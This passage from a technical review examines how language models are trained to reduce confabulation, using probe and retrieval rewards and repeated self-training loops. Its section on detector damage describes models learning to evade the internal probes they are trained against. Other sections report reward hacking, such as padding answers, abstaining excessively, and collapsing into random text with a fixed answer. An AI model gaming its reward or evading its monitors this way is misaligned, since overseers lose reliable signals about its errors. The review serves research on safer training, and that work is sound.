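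Outside this task, the training did little harm. Across ten standard tests, the largest change was a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU. Gemini rated the trained model's ordinary answers better than the original model's answers 50.9% of the time.

#### Probes, self-assessment and fine-tuning on corrections

The probes contain information that the model does not express when asked directly. To test this, the researchers sampled 256 repairs for each error from the untrained model and chose one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Choosing with the probes resolved 34% of detected errors, compared with 22% for the ratings. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's ratings as the reward, and the model became more prone to hallucination.

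A smaller experiment from the same early period is closer to training on a log. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on the recorded repairs they had used to train the correction probe. After 1,000 to 3,000 steps, the share of errors it corrected had risen by only 2 to 4 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning raised it by 12. The comparison is loose because they abandoned fine-tuning without scaling up its data and do not say whether they removed the failed corrections first. Gemma had also written these corrections without retrieved evidence. Still, the result suggests that a modest set of recorded corrections may not be enough.

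### The cost of the reward and the choice of grader

To estimate the savings, Prasad and colleagues priced the first 300 steps with Gemini as the grader. At 32,768 graded repairs per step and $35 per 1,000 searches, the searches alone would cost $344,064. Computing the rewards with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 processors, or $3,818, which is 90 times less. (Goodfire's article gives roughly $2,500 for the whole training run, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure for the rewards alone.)

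This comparison leaves out the cost of creating the probes. Gemini checked each of the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and then graded 660,000 repairs. If each request is priced as one search, this work adds about $58,000. The first training run would then be five or six times cheaper than using Gemini throughout, rather than 90 times. Later runs could reuse the probes as long as they still work.

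The developer ran the evaluation, and Gemini graded both the probes' training data and the final answers. This is a better test than AutoRAG-LoRA's, in which one classifier both triggered the training and measured its success. A bad repair that the probes alone accept would still fail Gemini's check. But if Gemini tends to reject true claims about small villages because it cannot find them online, the probes would learn the same tendency. The model would then learn to withdraw such claims, and Gemini would count the withdrawals as improvements.

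The researchers checked more than 500 labels with their own searches, but they do not report how many were wrong. Some of the published grades are also generous. In one example, the model first wrote that the European Commission blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, then wrote that it was not aware of such a case in 2005 and advised the user to check the source. Gemini graded this as a proper retraction. But the Commission did block the merger, in 2019, and a reader could easily conclude from the reply that it never had. The 58% figure would be more convincing if a model from another developer had done the grading and people had checked a sample of the grades.

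### Rewarding answers that no document contradicts

Retrieved documents can provide the reward without a probe. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward. The model answers a question without documents. A search over stored web pages then finds the passages closest to its answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer against them. The answer earns 1 if Qwen3-32B finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

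The abstract describes this rule as a reward for entirely correct answers, but an answer can also earn 1 if it contains a false claim that no passage mentions. The table applies the rule to Ellersby.

| Model's answer | The museum page is among the passages | No passage mentions the closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 0 | 1 |
| 1968 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 1 |

To leave fewer questions in the last column, Chen and colleagues searched Google in advance for up to ten pages per question and dropped questions with fewer than three. This makes contradictions easier to find, but probably also removes many obscure questions like the one about Ellersby.

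The model could earn 1 every time by always saying "I don't know". A second term in the training objective discourages this:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward for answers y to questions x. The KL term is the reverse KL described earlier, here between the trained model π and the original model π₀, and the constant β sets its weight. For a single question, mathematicians know the best possible solution:

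π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.001, the value used for the 8-billion-parameter model, this removes contradicted answers almost entirely and leaves the others in their original proportions. Suppose the model originally says 1968 with probability 0.05, "I don't know" with 0.10 and a wrong year with 0.85. With the museum page among the passages, the ideal result is 1968 with probability 0.33 and "I don't know" with 0.67.

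Real training only approximates this, because the model uses the same weights for every question. The formula still shows that the reward is never higher for 1968 than for "I don't know". The model keeps giving right answers only because the KL term keeps it close to its original behaviour. A model that never says 1968 would not learn to say it this way.

#### Results on hallucination, abstention and other skills

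The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025. The first two columns give the share of false claims in long answers about people and other subjects. PopQA tests obscure facts, and GPQA tests difficult science. AlpacaEval measures how often an automatic judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Training | False claims, biographies | False claims, other subjects | Wrong answers, PopQA | Wrong answers, GPQA | AlpacaEval |
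|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| Supervised, on its own most accurate answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| DPO, on its own more and less accurate answers | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| Reward from a general quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
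| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9% |

The binary reward did best on all four measures of error, and the smaller Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. Supervised training on a fixed set of answers barely helped. Chen and colleagues say this is because the answers come from the original model, still contain errors and do not change as the model improves. A log of the model's past answers would have the same limitations. The general quality judge increased false claims in long answers, much as Gemma's own ratings did in Goodfire's earlier experiment.

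On the short questions, the model improved mostly by abstaining. After training, it declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. The published rates imply that right answers on PopQA fell only from about 20% to 18%, while wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points. Right answers fell more on GPQA, from about 49% to 44%, while wrong answers fell by 22 points. When Chen and colleagues told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before training or slightly better, so it had not forgotten the answers.

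In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. A binary reward encourages such cuts. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being contradicted, an answer with 30 claims would receive the reward 21% of the time and one with 14 claims 49% of the time. Dropping the least certain claims raises the chance further.

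The same incentive can also make a model write very short, uninformative answers. This happened in one test with β at 0.001, and raising β to 0.003 prevented it. The main Qwen3-8B results used the lower value, so this test was presumably run on the smaller model, and a developer would have to tune β for each model.

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are supported can game the reward in a different way, by adding true but irrelevant statements or replacing details with generalities. With this reward, the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. The binary reward gives no partial credit for such padding.

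The model largely kept its other skills, and its average over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions went from 61.6% to 62.2%. This is partly because Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever the score on any of these tests fell by more than 10%. They do not seem to have applied this rule in the same way to the model rewarded for supported claims, which lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the comparison is less fair.

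The evaluation used OpenAI models to check the long answers, not Qwen3-32B, which gave the rewards during training. A model that had only learned to get high rewards from Qwen3-32B would therefore improve less in this evaluation than in training.

This method needs questions with relevant pages attached, which a developer with a log already has. For Ellersby, the developer would keep the question and the museum page, ignore both recorded answers, and have the current model answer again. An error on the page would still make the reward wrong. If the page says 1968 but the station closed in 1969, the true answer would earn 0, while 1968 and "I don't know" would earn 1.

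### How training can spoil a detector

Using a probe as a reward can stop the probe from detecting a confabulation without stopping the model from producing it, because training changes the activations that the probe reads. A document check does not carry this risk. The simple probe described earlier computes p = σ(w·h + b) from the activations h. Suppose w·h + b is 2 when the model writes 1962, so the probe gives an 88% chance that the claim is false. If training shifts the activations until w·h + b is −2, the probe gives 12%, but the model can still write 1962 if its later layers adjust to the shift.

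Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later study from Goodfire, separate the two effects mathematically. If s(y) is the probe's score for answer y and training tries to lower its average, the gradient, which determines how the weights change, has two parts:

gradient = E[s(y) × ∇ ln π(y|x)] + E[∇s(y)]

The first part makes high-scoring answers less likely, which changes what the model writes. The second lowers an answer's score without changing its text. A developer can drop the second part by treating the score as a constant and not passing gradients through the probe. This protects only partially if the probe still runs on the model being trained, because updates to the model also change the activations that determine future scores. Fel and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained against internal detectors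 learned to evade them.

#### Scoring on a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues instead run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes a repair, which is fed to the frozen copy, and the probes score it from the copy's activations. A given text therefore gets the same score throughout training, and changes in the trained model's own activations don't affect its reward unless they change the text it writes.

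The model could still find wording that fools the probe on the frozen copy, such as a confident phrase that often accompanied successful corrections in the probe's training data. The checks for readable, specific repairs make this harder but do not rule it out. Prasad and colleagues accept that a model trained for longer might learn to get around the probes.

A frozen copy also limits what the model can learn, because the copy has only the original model's knowledge. If the original model had learned nothing about Ellersby, the copy's activations probably cannot distinguish a correction to 1968 from one to 1971. The probe can then reward a retraction, but it has no basis for rewarding the right year.

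The probes in this study worked about as well after training as before. Using the reward probes to choose among 32 repairs resolved 55% of detected errors, whether the probes read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. The monitoring probes, which did not supply the reward, detected 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. The researchers do not report a training run that scored the trained model's own activations, so these results cannot show how much the frozen copy contributed.

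Fel and colleagues provide better evidence on that question, though not for confabulation. In their experiments on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating at the task, the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradients passed through its score, but letting gradients through badly damaged it, even when the cheating stopped. In a test on harmful answers, a detector on a frozen copy of the model led to less harmful behaviour for the same usefulness than continually updated probes did, and kept the trained model easier to monitor.

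The paper describes three ways a detector can fail. The information may move to another direction in the activations, where a newly trained linear probe can detect it. This retraining worked in most of the paper's settings. The information may also disappear from the layer that the probe reads, or remain there in a form that only a more complex probe can read.

### Do probes still work after training against toxicity?

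Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using probes to train the small model Gemma-3-1B. For preference training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The reply with the lowest probe toxicity score became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. For supervised training, the model learned to reproduce toxic comments, with the probe's score added to the loss as a penalty. Gradients passed through the probe only in the supervised method.

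The table shows the share of toxic replies and the AUC of three kinds of probe after training. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. Held-out probes were not used to train the model. Retrained probes were trained on the activations of the trained model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
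| Preference, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The probes still worked very well after preference training. One likely reason is that the probe had scored every reply before training began so, as with a frozen copy, changing the activations could not improve the scores. Wehner and Fritz suggest instead that preference training encourages the model to preserve the features that separate the two replies. Neither explanation fully accounts for the first row, where training with a text classifier damaged probes that the training had never used.

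In supervised training, the single probe's AUC fell from 0.974 without the penalty to 0.942 with it, and retraining the probe brought it back to 0.973. This is consistent with the activations having moved slightly away from what the old probe measured. The penalty achieved little, since 35% of replies were still toxic.

All these differences are uncertain because Wehner and Fritz trained each version once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, which gives each rate a margin of error of 6 to 10 percentage points. Toxicity can also be recognized from the text alone, unlike a confabulated year, which looks just like a true one.

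A probe's AUC can also stay high after its trigger stops working. Wehner and Fritz believe that the supervised training lowered the probe's scores overall but mostly kept their order. Suppose two false claims score 0.80 and 0.75 and a true one scores 0.30 before training, and the same claims score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10 afterwards. The AUC is 1 both times, but a trigger set at 0.7 catches both false claims before training and neither afterwards. The developer would have to reset the threshold using claims from the trained model, newly labelled by people or from outside evidence.

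## How mistaken triggers can reinforce themselves

A developer who runs the loop once can compare the model before and after training. Repeating the loop adds the risk that a mistake in the first log will cause more mistakes in the second, because the trained model writes the answers for the second log and its own signal determines which of them trigger a search.

### Four routes from one mistake to the next round

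The table shows four ways this could happen to the Ellersby question, assuming that the station really closed in 1968.

| Route | First round | What the mistake changes | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten answer | The model answers 1968 three times out of five. The trigger fires, and the search returns a page about another station, which closed in 1974. | The model learns to answer 1974. | It answers 1974 every time, so no search starts. |
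| Silence taken as proof | The model answers 1962 five times, and no search starts. | 1962 enters the training data as an approved answer. | The model is surer of 1962. |
| Retrained detector | The same missed 1962 gets the label "true". | The detector learns from this label. | It lets 1962 and similar errors through. |
| Published error | A user copies 1962 to a local history website. | The website joins the pages that a search can find. | A search finds the website and confirms 1962. |

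In the first route, a false alarm triggers a search that returns a bad page. Researchers have observed the early steps separately. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, searching for every question lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, and Kaplan and colleagues' model learned invented facts almost completely. The later step, in which the model gives the new wrong answer consistently enough to prevent another search, is an inference. In the illustration with 10,000 answers, only 20 log entries start this way.

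The evidence for the second route is partial. In the illustration, about a tenth of the answers that triggered no search were wrong, and training would use these errors as correct answers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on its own answers in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, and the answers it was most confident about became less accurate. Their experiment had no trigger and no retrieval, so the effect on a trigger is an inference.

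The third route is also an inference. If the developer labels every answer that triggered no search as true, 880 of the 2,000 confabulations in the illustration get the wrong label. A detector that reproduced these labels perfectly would miss the same 44% as the old one. It could do better only if what it learned from the other 56% carried over to the mislabeled ones. In the closest experiment, from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a model's own majority vote judged its answers, and the vote became a worse judge as the model deteriorated. The experiment did not include retraining a separate detector.

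The fourth route needs no training, and a copied error could mislead other assistants too. The evidence for this route is indirect. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents that wrote false notes about their tasks and followed them in later attempts. The agents retrieved these notes from their own memory, not from the web, where an assistant would find a published error.

The routes can also combine. Once the model always answers 1974, the next log contains no search for this question, and 1974 can enter the training data as an approved answer.

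### How quickly errors could grow

A simple model with invented numbers shows when errors would accumulate. Suppose that each wrong record in one round leads to R wrong records in the next. After n rounds, W₀ wrong records have become

Wₙ = W₀ × Rⁿ

With a growth factor of R = 1.3, 100 wrong records become 130, then 169, then 220. If checks remove a share c of the wrong records before each round of training, the growth factor falls to R × (1 − c). When c is 30%, the factor is 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and 100 wrong records become 91, then 83, then 75.

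Errors shrink when R × (1 − c) is below 1, which means

c > 1 − 1/R

The checks must catch more than 23% of the wrong records if R = 1.3, and more than half if R = 2.

R depends on how training affects an error. A wrong year has an R of 0 if nobody asks about it again and it affects no other answer. If the error returns once in the next round, R is 1. R is above 1 if the error spreads, for example to stations with similar names, or if training makes the trigger fire less often in general.

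Some errors remain even when the condition is met, because the loop also produces new ones. If 100 new wrong records get past the checks every round and the factor is 0.91, the total settles at 100/(1 − 0.91), or about 1,100. With a factor of 0.5, it settles at 200. A developer therefore has good reason to check far more than the minimum.

An average catch rate can also mislead. Suppose the checks catch half of 60 obvious errors and none of 40 confident ones. Suppose also that each error leads only to errors of its own kind. In the first round, the checks catch 30% of all errors, as before.

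| Round | Obvious errors | Confident errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | 39 | 52 | 91 |
| 2 | 25 | 68 | 93 |
| 3 | 16 | 88 | 104 |
| 4 | 11 | 114 | 125 |

The total falls at first, but R is above 1 for the errors that the checks never catch, so these eventually make up most of the total. A developer who stopped measuring after one round would wrongly conclude that the checks were sufficient.

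### How silence can increase confidence

Suppose many users ask about Ellersby. The model answers 1962 70% of the time and gives various other years the rest of the time. The trigger does not fire when at least four of five answers agree, which happens about 53% of the time. In these cases, 1962 makes up about 86% of the first answers, because they are mainly cases where 1962 dominates the sample.

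If the developer trains on these first answers and the model learns their proportions exactly, the probability of 1962 rises from 70% to 86%. The trigger then doesn't fire about 86% of the time, and after another round about 94% of the time. The training strengthens whichever answer was already most common, so it helps if that answer is right.

Training on every answer, without selection, would have no such effect on average. The model gives 1962 70% of the time, so 1962 would make up 70% of the training data, and the model would have no reason to change. Sumit and colleagues state this result in general form:

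E[∇ ln π(y|x)] = Σ π(y|x) ∇ ln π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = 0

The expression on the left is the average change to the model's weights when it trains on samples of its own answers. It is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers always add to 1. Overconfidence therefore has to come from how the developer samples, selects or repeats the answers.

#### Five rounds of self-training

To find the cause in practice, Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions. They fine-tuned it on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds. They tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions before and after training.

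Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, it fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so the number of wrong answers in this group of 120 rose from about 16 to 24. A trigger based on doubt would be most likely to miss these errors, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the change.

The researchers also measured overall confidence. They rescaled the original model's confidence so that its average matched the model's accuracy, then applied the same scaling to the trained model. The trained model's confidence was 4.9 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

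Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60%, mostly because of two ordinary settings. The model trained on each answer twice, and the sampling method excluded the least likely words. When the researchers trained on each answer once and sampled without exclusions, the entropy stayed flat, though they ran this version only once.

Another single run is closer to the second route. The researchers trained only on the more confident half of the answers, and the model's confidence ended up 4.6 points above its accuracy. Training on a random half instead left confidence 0.3 points below accuracy. The direction of this effect agrees with the Ellersby calculation.

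#### Adding outside answers

One version replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers, which makes it the most like a loop with retrieval. Confidence in that version moved the other way and ended 19 points below accuracy. In the Ellersby system, this would probably lead to more needless searches rather than more missed confabulations.

It is unclear how far this applies to a log of corrections. The reference answers were right, while about 10% of the corrected answers in the illustration were wrong. Corrections would also make up a smaller share of the data, because only 13% of the answers triggered a search. Replacing a quarter of the answers still lowered confidence by 14 points in a single run. So retrieval may prevent overconfidence, but the result depends on how the developer mixes corrections with answers that triggered no search.

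Sumit and colleagues corrected most of the shift in overall confidence without labelled answers. After each round, they rescaled the model's confidence until its average entropy on the test questions matched that of the rescaled original model. This worked almost as well as rescaling with labelled answers. It could help a developer keep the trigger's threshold meaningful, but it may not correct how answers rank by confidence. If a wrong answer ranks among the most confident, lowering the confidence of all answers may leave it there.

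### Rewarding agreement

Reinforcement learning can push a model much harder towards agreeing with itself. Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, write 32 solutions to each problem. Without giving the model the real answers, they treated the most common final answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it.

At first this worked very well. On two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained with the real answers. On the third, DAPO (17,398 problems, mostly from competitions), it reached about 75% of the final performance of the model trained with real answers. Its peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's on all three sets.

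After 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO, accuracy collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem was. These solutions all received the full reward because their answers agreed. The same collapse occurred on one of the easier training sets when training continued for more than two passes.

The researchers tried three remedies:

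- They had the original model choose the majority answers once, then kept those labels fixed throughout training. This kept training stable and gave comparable performance.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, which prevented the collapse over three passes. They could select these problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed, without knowing the correct answers.
- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Performance peaked at nearly the same step on all the tests, so a set with 1% of the DAPO problems was enough.

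A loop that rewards agreement with a retrieved page is less prone to this problem, because giving the same year for every question would contradict most pages. The problem returns if the developer also rewards the model for not triggering a search. If the trigger measures disagreement among the model's answers, repeating the same wrong year would avoid a search just as well as repeating the right one.

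#### The same votes, with opposite results

The training objective also matters. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to identify product features, such as the pattern on a shirt, from photographs. The model first learned from 627 labelled examples and reached 75.1% accuracy. It then wrote seven answers to each question about unlabelled products, and the most common answer became the label if enough of the seven agreed.

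| Unlabelled products | Supervised training on the most common answer | Preference training on the same votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| 2,000 | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| 3,000 | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| 4,000 | 73.1% | 85.2% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% | 85.7% |

Supervised training helped with the smallest set but did more damage as the set grew. Kulkarni suggests that the model concentrated on a few answers and reinforced its early mistakes, but did not test this explanation. Preference training did better, possibly because it used the minority answers as examples to avoid or because it compared the model with a fixed reference copy.

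As in the LLaVA studies, the model still has the photographs as input when it answers, whereas the Ellersby model has to answer without its page. The result is therefore better evidence about the danger of copying majority answers than about how preference training benefits recall.

### Systematic errors do more harm than random ones

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, studied repeated self-training on problems whose answers a computer can check exactly. In their main experiment, they trained a very small model on 2 million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each round, the model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, then trained on its answers along with all the earlier data. Although its answers were not checked before training,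 the model learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

Results were worse on other tasks. When the digits were in the normal order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. In what the researchers call an "error avalanche", mistakes made one length harder to learn, which produced more mistakes at the next length.

They also triggered avalanches on purpose in the reversed additions. After five or 20 rounds, they replaced some answers with errors and continued for five more rounds. Some errors were random numbers of the right length, and others imitated the model's own mistakes, such as missing digits or final digits that were off by one. Accuracy crashed once the errors exceeded a certain level. That level was higher after 20 rounds than after five, and the imitated mistakes did more harm than random numbers.

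In a further test, accuracy held up even when random numbers replaced 80% of the answers in the newest set. The model's own wrong answers did more damage than random ones at a similar level of accuracy, probably because random errors contain no pattern to learn, while a model trained on answers that often lack a digit learns to leave out digits.

A log of corrections can contain systematic errors too. Suppose museum pages usually give the year a station's last crew stood down, but the official closure came a year later. Many corrected answers would then be one year early, and the model could learn to give the wrong kind of date for every station. Random errors in the years would probably spread less to other stations.

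The high tolerance for random errors is unlikely to carry over to a log of separate facts. Addition follows rules, so thousands of correct examples can outweigh a wrong one, but correct closing years for other villages don't help the model work out the year for Ellersby. Lee and colleagues also found that the model kept its individual mistakes. On problems it had answered wrongly in an earlier round, accuracy fell further as training continued, even though the model could still learn longer additions. Remembering individual mistakes is already the main problem for a log of separate facts.

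More data did not solve the problem either. The researchers compared ten models that had learned the first stage with varying success. Those that got more than 2% of the next problems wrong did worse when they trained on more of their own answers. For the most accurate models, the amount of data made no clear difference.

### False notes that return in later attempts

In the fourth route, an error returns as text in the model's input. Dixit and colleagues' agents worked in a similar way, with no change to their weights. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a note about what had gone wrong, and it read its notes before the next attempt.

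They examined existing logs of the older gpt-3.5-turbo on simulated household tasks, such as putting a cooled mug in a coffee machine. Fifty tasks led to at least one note. For 16 of these, at least half of the notes after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes for these 16 tasks named the right object. For the mug task, all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct instructions before every attempt.

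To test whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again without memory. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with the notes. It did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts, so the agent's lack of ability may have mattered more than the notes.

However, one table casts serious doubt on this comparison. It reports that the agent solved none of the 16 tasks with its notes, but also lists how many attempts each task took to solve. These numbers range from 2 to 14 and add up to 121, the number of notes. This suggests that the agent wrote a note after every failure and eventually succeeded on every task. If so, it solved 12 of the tasks within about ten attempts with its false notes, and only two without them. The notes clearly contained errors, but the evidence that they did more harm than good is weak.

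In another version, a program copied the failed actions from the record and gave them to the agent, so the agent did not have to diagnose the failure itself. The share of notes naming the right object rose to 86%, and the agent solved three tasks. The prompt also repeated the task description, which probably explains part of the increase. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in every note without this help but still solved only two tasks.

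This supports logging the exact passage that changed an answer instead of the model's explanation of its mistake, because a later check can compare the passage with its source. Unlike the agent's memory, a search can also return pages by other people that contradict the error, though this offers less protection if those people have copied the error.

### Evidence that errors need not accumulate

*MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) is a system that learns from its own confident answers, apparently without harm from the wrong ones. It keeps the language model's weights fixed and gives the model a growing memory of instructions for solving problems. If several answers to a problem agree, the system treats the majority answer as correct and uses the problem to add instructions and to train small classifiers that choose which instruction to apply. It then uses the instructions on problems where the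 answers disagree.

Agreed answers were sometimes wrong, especially on hard questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, they were right 97% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 80% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test. The majority answer was wrong on about 32 of the 159 science questions where the answers agreed.

On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the model's answers agreed on 17 of the 30 problems, and about four of those agreed answers were wrong. Tong and Gong trained the classifiers once on all 17 problems and once on only those with right answers. The full system scored 60.33% with the first training set and 60.00% with the second, a difference well within the margin of error, so the confidently wrong answers did no measurable harm.

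Four wrong answers are too few to show that such errors are generally harmless. MILES learns from individual steps, and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can contain correct ones, whereas the answer "1962" has none. When people graded a small sample of steps for correctness, those from wrong solutions scored 1.40 out of 2, compared with 1.85 for those from right solutions. The memory is also outside the model, so the experiment doesn't test what repeated fine-tuning on wrong answers would do.

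Broader evidence comes from research on model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on earlier models' text. The range of outputs narrows, and rare content disappears first. A closing year that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from most samples of five answers. If later models train only on such samples, they may never produce it again.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping real data alongside generated data prevents collapse, according to the review by Sumit and colleagues. Checking or correcting generated data before training can also prevent it. But Yi and colleagues found in 2025 that the gains from an outside checker level off or reverse unless the checker is perfectly reliable. The review also covers conflicting results on data selection. One study proved that selecting by the model's confidence prevents collapse in a particular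 setting, while another found that selection can speed up collapse if the selected data are biased.

A retrieval loop should be less prone to collapse than a model that trains only on its own text, because each search can bring back rare facts. However, only questions that trigger a search get this outside evidence. The other 87% of answers in the illustration get no more of it than they would in ordinary self-training.

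### Safeguards across rounds

#### Fixed label sources

Shafayat and colleagues' experiment showed that using labels that stay fixed as the model changes keeps the judge from deteriorating along with it. Scoring answers on a frozen copy works similarly. A fixed source still repeats its original mistakes in every round, so it limits how fast errors grow but does not correct them.

Labels such as "can answer" are an exception, because they go out of date as the model changes. The developer should update them using fixed outside evidence rather than the trained model's assessment of itself.

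#### Original data

The developer can include questions with verified answers in every round of training. Lee and colleagues kept their original correct additions throughout, but normal-order addition still collapsed without a filter. The developer therefore also needs to check new records. Verified answers mainly protect the facts they cover, so a collection about capitals will not correct a wrong year for Ellersby.

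The mix also affects the trigger. Adding reference answers made the model underconfident in Sumit and colleagues' tests, so the developer should measure the false-alarm rate after each round and reset the threshold if necessary.

#### Independent sources

Two sources provide stronger evidence than one only if they make different mistakes. If two pages each give the wrong year for an event 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time, and they give the same wrong year even less often. If one page copied the other, both give the same wrong year 10% of the time.

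Lee and colleagues tested a similar principle on multiplication by training five models and keeping only answers on which at least four agreed. This raised the accuracy of the training data for one type of problem from 31% to 93.3%. On harder problems, voting worked less well when the five models trained on the same generated answers than when each trained on its own. A single model trained on five times as much of its own data did worse than one trained on the smaller amount.

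For Ellersby, the developer could require a second page with a different original source, such as a newspaper from the time. Pages that existed before the assistant's launch cannot contain its errors, so they are especially useful against the fourth route. They may still contain errors made by people or older models, and they don't help with recent events.

#### Removable adapters

If each round's changes are in a separate LoRA adapter, the developer can remove them when a test reveals a problem. Keeping a complete copy of the earlier model also lets the developer undo the changes, but takes more storage. Neither Sumit and colleagues nor Kulkarni tested removing an adapter as a remedy, although both used adapters. Sumit and colleagues merged each adapter into the model's weights before the next round.

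Removing an adapter leaves its other effects in place. The answers it produced may already be in the log, in the data used to retrain a detector or on a website. A later adapter may also depend on the removed one. The developer needs to record which model version produced each answer, remove all records from the faulty version and retrain anything that used them.

#### Stopping rules

A stopping rule needs a test set that is kept out of the log, the training data and the tuning of the trigger. People should verify the test set's answers using sources that the loop doesn't use. When performance on this set falls, the developer stops the loop or returns to an earlier version. If the developer also uses the set to choose among many versions, it gradually stops being an independent test, so the developer should reserve a second set for the final evaluation.

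The rule should consider both accuracy and the number of wrong answers that trigger no search, because accuracy hardly changed in Sumit and colleagues' experiment while the most confident answers got worse. The random audits described earlier can count these wrong answers on real users' questions.

The test set also has to be large. In Sumit and colleagues' test, the most confident fifth contained 120 answers. At 86.7% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, nearly as large as the decline they found. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,100 confident answers, and so about 5,500 questions. Comparing the same questions before and after training can detect a smaller change, but a few hundred questions would probably be too few to detect slow growth in confident errors.
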